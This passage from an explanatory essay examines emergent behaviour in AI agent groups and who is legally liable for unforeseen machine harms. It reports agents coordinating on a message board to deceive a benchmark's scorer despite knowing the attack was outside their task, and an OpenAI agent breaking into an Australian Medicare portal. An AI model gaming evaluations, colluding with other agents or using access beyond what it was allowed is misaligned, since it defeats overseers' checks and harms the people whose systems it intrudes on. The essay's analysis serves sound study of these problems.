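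Some conventions developed more gradually. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had grown too long. About eight hours after that, an agent saw one of these mailboxes and copied it, and the practice spread. Agents also used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another's work. These rules sometimes failed, as when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead.

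Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information that only other agents could use. Agents recruiting others for this looked for ones with little budget left and pressed those who were reluctant to keep their promises. METR concludes that the group achieved some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time.

The attack grew out of one of these joint projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few had ethical doubts, and at least one refused, but these doubts rarely changed what agents did.

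METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Early accounts had said that they were after the test's answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. But the agents had already found a general way to produce the right answers. They had also read the published paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got those answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

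METR used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
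| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and did not have time to check these labels in detail. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how impressive their coordination was. The stated reasons may also differ from what drove the behaviour, as with any language model's account of itself.

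### Fromm's types of emergence

The computer scientist Jochen Fromm classified emergence in 2005 mainly by the feedback between a system and its parts. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply his four types to AI agents:

- Type I has no feedback from the whole to its parts. A clock shows the time because its fixed parts work as intended, and waves form on water without intention.
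- Type II has such feedback. It is usually stable if some influences reinforce a change and others counteract it, and unstable if all of them work in one direction.
- Type III has many feedback loops or parts that adapt, as in a social network.
- Type IV produces entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture.

Fromm calls Type II emergence "weak" and Type IV "strong", but he uses those words differently from Bedau and Chalmers. A Type IV system might be fully deducible from its parts. Darius and colleagues know of no group of AI agents that shows Type IV emergence. Their example of unstable Type II emergence is a loop in which language models train on uncorrected web text that earlier models wrote, so errors accumulate. People can make the loop stable by correcting the text.

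Applied to the cases here, the scheme gives these results:

| Case | Main feedback | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Selling raised volume and lowered prices, which led to more selling | II, unstable until the pause |
| Naming game | A match reinforced a letter and a mismatch discouraged it | II, stable |
| Number-guessing game | The group's error corrected every agent's next guess | II, stable or unstable |
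| Hugging Face incident | Messages, assignments, copied conventions and changing plans | III |

The guessing game shows a limit of the scheme, because stability depends on the parts as well as on the direction of the feedback. Every group gets the same feedback, but agents that all respond alike overshoot, while agents with different roles can settle on the target. Type III is also very broad. It describes how complicated the Hugging Face agents' interactions were, but does not explain why any agent joined.

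### Agreement, imitation or a shared tendency

Nobody had specified the message board, its division of labour or the attack before 8 July, so the organisation was emergent in Johnson's sense. In its first hours it also fits the narrower idea of self-organisation, because agents found the board and joined in without a leader. Later, coordinators planned much of the work. Their rise was unplanned, but when one of them wrote an assignment and another agent carried it out, that was ordinary delegation.

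Unlike ants, which don't know their colony's aim, these agents could read about the group's aim and reason about whether to support it. In this respect they were more like the residents of the West Village. An agent could understand that the group wanted to deceive the scorer without reading all 70,000 messages. Explicit agreement might therefore be enough to explain the joint effort, without assuming that it arose from local rules. Imitation might also explain it, if agents joined because others did.

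The agents might also have acted alike without influencing one another, because nearly all of them ran the same model on similar tasks. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know of it. Two agents also apparently invented mailboxes separately. The news site CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI found the behaviour in its research environment more than two months before the incident. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases. The agents may therefore have tended to cooperate before they started using the board.

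METR's evidence suggests that all these processes played a part. The copied mailbox is a clear case of imitation, and requests for consent show explicit agreement. Participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that the method worked. That timing points to influence between agents, but it doesn't distinguish copying from a reasoned response to good news. Researchers could separate the explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed simulation and changing one thing at a time:

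| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tendency | Give agents the same tasks and opportunities, but no contact | About as many try the same thing alone |
| Imitation | Show how many others have joined, but no plans or reasons | More join when the number is higher, even if the number is false |
| Explicit agreement | Show plans and requests, but hide how many have joined | Agents join when the plan serves their aim and decline when it doesn't |
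| Unplanned organisation | Repeat the full test many times from the same prompts | Different leaders, conventions and projects arise in different runs |

The last result would be compatible with either of the two before it, because agents can agree to every step, or copy every step, without any of them choosing the organisation that results. If the same leadership roles, conventions and projects appeared every time, the model's training and the tasks would explain more of the outcome, and chance encounters on the board less.

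Outside researchers can't currently run these tests on the model most involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and restricted research access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol remains available, but it made up only about one in twenty of the agents.

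## Responsibility for behaviour nobody foresaw

Explaining why a machine did something unexpected doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the harm it caused. Courts usually decide that by looking at what somebody intended, controlled or could have foreseen, and emergent behaviour makes all three harder to establish.

Suppose a courier company runs delivery robots on city pavements. The robots learn from each trip and are rewarded for fast deliveries. One learns to save two minutes by going down a clinic's wheelchair ramp, a route no engineer had considered. At the bottom, it rounds a blind corner and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks her hip.

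Calo discusses a similar case and describes the worry that there would be a victim but no perpetrator. How serious that worry is depends on which legal rule the pedestrian or a prosecutor relies on.

### Criminal intent

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the courier company meant to hurt the pedestrian, knew that the robot would, or at least knowingly ran a serious risk. For Balkin, the easy case is a person who programs a robot to harm someone. A manager who read five reports of near misses on ramps and kept the robots running would also be at risk of conviction, because that looks like recklessness. But if no robot had ever used a ramp before, nobody at the company had a guilty state of mind about the injury.

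Calo suggests that legislators could create a minor offence of deploying a machine that is physically capable of a specific harm and then causes it. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent. A conviction would publicly acknowledge the victim's injury, and the threat of conviction would discourage people from using dangerous machines without good reason.

He grants that American criminal law mostly reserves liability without fault for small matters such as traffic violations and a few especially sensitive crimes. Balkin also doubts that such liability suits criminal law. The offence would depend heavily on luck, since two companies could release identical robots after identical tests, and only the one whose robot happened to injure a pedestrian would be guilty.

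### Negligence and the kind of harm

The pedestrian is more likely to sue for compensation. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. She must also show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if

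B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the company has 500 robots, each with a one in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, at an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss is 500 × 0.001 × $200,000, or $100,000 a year. If slowing down at blind corners would prevent half of these injuries, it would save $50,000. If it costs only $30,000 in slower deliveries, the company is careless to leave it out. The company can make this calculation without predicting that a robot will ever use a ramp. It needs to know roughly how often its robots hit people.

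British judges drew a similar distinction in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

But the answer depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided soon afterwards, an asbestos cement cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody at the factory knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The worker lost the case, although anyone could have foreseen burns from a splash.

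The pedestrian's case is much closer to the boy's. A collision is the first danger most people would think of when a heavy machine shares their pavement. The case would be harder to make if the robot had learned to hold lifts by sending false alarms, and a patient had suffered because a surgeon was stuck downstairs.

### Res ipsa loquitur

Even if the company was careless, the pedestrian may be unable to prove it, because the company has the robot's records. Courts can address this problem by inferring negligence from the accident, under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

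The standard case is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The judges decided that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the dealer to explain. Calo points out that the rule also prompts the side that has the information to reveal it, though modern rules on disclosing evidence have made this less important.

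In the traditional American version, the claimant must also show that the defendant had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury. In 1948 a Californian court heard the case of a woman hit by an armchair thrown from a hotel window during celebrations of the end of the war with Japan. She lost because the hotel shared control of its furniture with its guests. The courier company could similarly argue that it shared control of the robot with the manufacturer, and the manufacturer that it shared control with whoever wrote the software. Calo imagines a hospital where several robotic systems help to diagnose and treat one patient, so that perhaps nobody has exclusive control.

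Courts have relaxed this condition before. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder and couldn't tell who had caused it. California's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and left it to them to explain what had happened. A court could treat the companies behind a robot the same way.

The inference also relies on common experience of what carelessness looks like, a difficulty Calo doesn't stress. Most people know how barrels behave, but few know how often a carefully designed learning robot hurts someone, so the inference becomes weaker as the behaviour becomes more novel.

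### Defective products and many contributors

Under strict product liability, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but she must show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. This works well if a wheel falls off, but here every part did what its designers intended. She would have to challenge the design itself, and American courts often judge a design by comparing its risks with its benefits, much as they do in negligence cases. Calo adds that the injury generally has to be foreseeable even where liability is otherwise strict.

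She also has to decide whom to sue. Balkin's list of possible defendants includes the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designers of the hardware and operating system, and the programmers. The harm could also come from a combination of changes that might each be harmless alone, such as a mapping firm marking the ramp as an ordinary path, an update letting the robot corner faster, and the courier company tightening its delivery targets.

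Balkin accepts that some injury is foreseeable whenever a new technology arrives, but says individual contributors may not be able to foresee how and when it will happen. Making them liable without fault would solve this problem, but he worries it could discourage innovation in a young industry.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

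1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore can't, in principle, predict or control some of what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

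Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The first premise is the weakest. Someone who drops bricks off a roof without looking can't predict whom the bricks will hit, but is plainly responsible if one hits somebody. Controlling something doesn't require predicting everything it does. The courier company couldn't predict the ramp, but it could have kept its robots to approved streets, capped their speed, or switched off learning once they left the test site.

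Choosing an unpredictable machine is also a decision, as Calo's phrase "unpredictability by design" implies. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that regulation should cover people's choice to use AI in the first place.

These replies don't settle every case. Suppose the company had tested its robots thoroughly, limited their speed, and chosen them because couriers on bicycles injured more people. Then nobody would have behaved badly, and it would be unfair to blame anyone, just as it would be when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. Lawmakers can still require the company to pay, since compensation doesn't require blame. Matthias's argument therefore weakens the case for moral blame and criminal punishment more than it weakens the pedestrian's claim for money.

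### Risky agents or domesticated animals

Ayres and Balkin propose to stop looking for a machine's intentions. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts on somebody's behalf, with the people and companies that use it in the position of the principal. Courts would use two methods:

- They would treat the program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- They would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to an external standard, usually reasonable care. Where the law already imposes a stricter duty on people, the same duty would apply.

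A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human courier with a robot. Ayres and Balkin also explain why humans sometimes deserve a more lenient legal test. In American law, a critic who defames a public figure is liable only if she knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, because a harsher rule might frighten people out of speaking. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

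This is a good answer to a company that tries to avoid responsibility by arguing that its machine had no intent. It helps less with behaviour nobody could have foreseen, because both methods still depend on what was foreseeable or reasonable. Ayres and Balkin mention strict liability as one possible standard, but they don't say when it should replace reasonable care for an ordinary robot.

In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) starts from the kind of machine involved, placing AI systems on a continuum from tool to person and looking for the closest thing that courts already know how to deal with. He divides emergence into unpredictability, which affects whether people could have foreseen an act, and agency, which affects whether the machine itself could respond to legal penalties. He also considers social valence, the extent to which people treat something as a person.

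| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Child | High | High | Very high |
| Domesticated animal | Low | Low | High |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high | Low |
| Corporation | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Cofone compares a self-driving car to a domesticated animal. If the car's software fails and it drives off a cliff, he argues, the manufacturer should pay even if the failure was unexpected, because the manufacturer can prevent such failures at the lowest cost. He rejects the comparison with a child because parents are liable for poor supervision, whereas a car maker needs an incentive to take care before the car reaches the road.

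Under this approach, the pedestrian would probably win a claim against whoever owns the robot's software. If the robot's routes were very erratic, the closest comparison might be a wild animal, whose keeper is also strictly liable.

But the comparison with a dog brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Cofone acknowledges in a footnote that an owner is traditionally liable only once a dog has shown that it is dangerous, typically after "one free bite", though many American states have stricter statutes. Under the traditional rule, the owner of the first robot to go down a ramp would not be liable for the harm it caused. Cofone's reasoning about who can prevent the harm most cheaply is more convincing than his comparison with a dog.

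Neither proposal makes the robot a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making it a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. She observes that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace. A robot that was a legal person but had no money or human officeholder would be of little use to the pedestrian.

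### European rules for products that learn

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot that went on sale earlier stays under the old rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

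Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the pedestrian doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

This doesn't make every learned behaviour a defect, but the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Courts use a preamble to help interpret the binding articles.

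A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that can still update the courier's robots would therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that the robot learned the shortcut after it was sold.

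The rules on evidence deal with the problem behind *res ipsa loquitur*:

- If the pedestrian presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
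- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but such help can still matter a lot to an injured person. Calo gives the example of Toyota drivers who blamed software for sudden acceleration. To investigate, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA engineers, which an injured pedestrian can't do.

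The directive also eases Balkin's problem of many contributors. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves.

A manufacturer still has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It isn't enough that this manufacturer failed to foresee it. A simulation that included ramps would probably have revealed the shortcut, so the defence should fail here. It might succeed for behaviour that no available test could have exposed, which would leave a narrower version of Matthias's gap.

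### Two rulings on chatbots

Recent decisions have focused on the company behind the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

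OpenAI has since won a lawsuit that Ayres and Balkin discuss as pending. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users about errors and Walters hadn't shown that it failed to take reasonable care. As Ayres and Balkin recommend, the judge considered what OpenAI had done to reduce mistakes. Neither case involved physical injury, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to the pedestrian.

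### The Medicare portal

An Australian case in 2026 shows how governments respond before any court has ruled. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

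OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff there noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised. This fits Rajagopalan's point about officeholders, because parliament could question an executive about an agent that could not itself take responsibility.

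Much of the criticism concerned what people did after the breach. Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Critics could fault the company for waiting almost a month after it had recorded the incident, regardless of what the agent intended or whether anyone could have predicted the break-in.

The legal basis for holding OpenAI responsible is uncertain. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend", and reports that the government's taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI's statement matters because one of Australia's main federal hacking offences requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute fault to a company if its corporate culture tolerated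 or led to lawbreaking, but they would need evidence about how OpenAI supervised its agents.

A negligence claim would depend on what the company knew by June about its agents' attempts to get round restrictions, and on how well it had confined the agents. The European directive would not help the government even if it applied in Australia, because it entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, and the government suffered none of these.

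Liability rules also work only if someone discovers the harm. The pedestrian knows that a robot hit her, but Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undetected if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government is considering a requirement to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.
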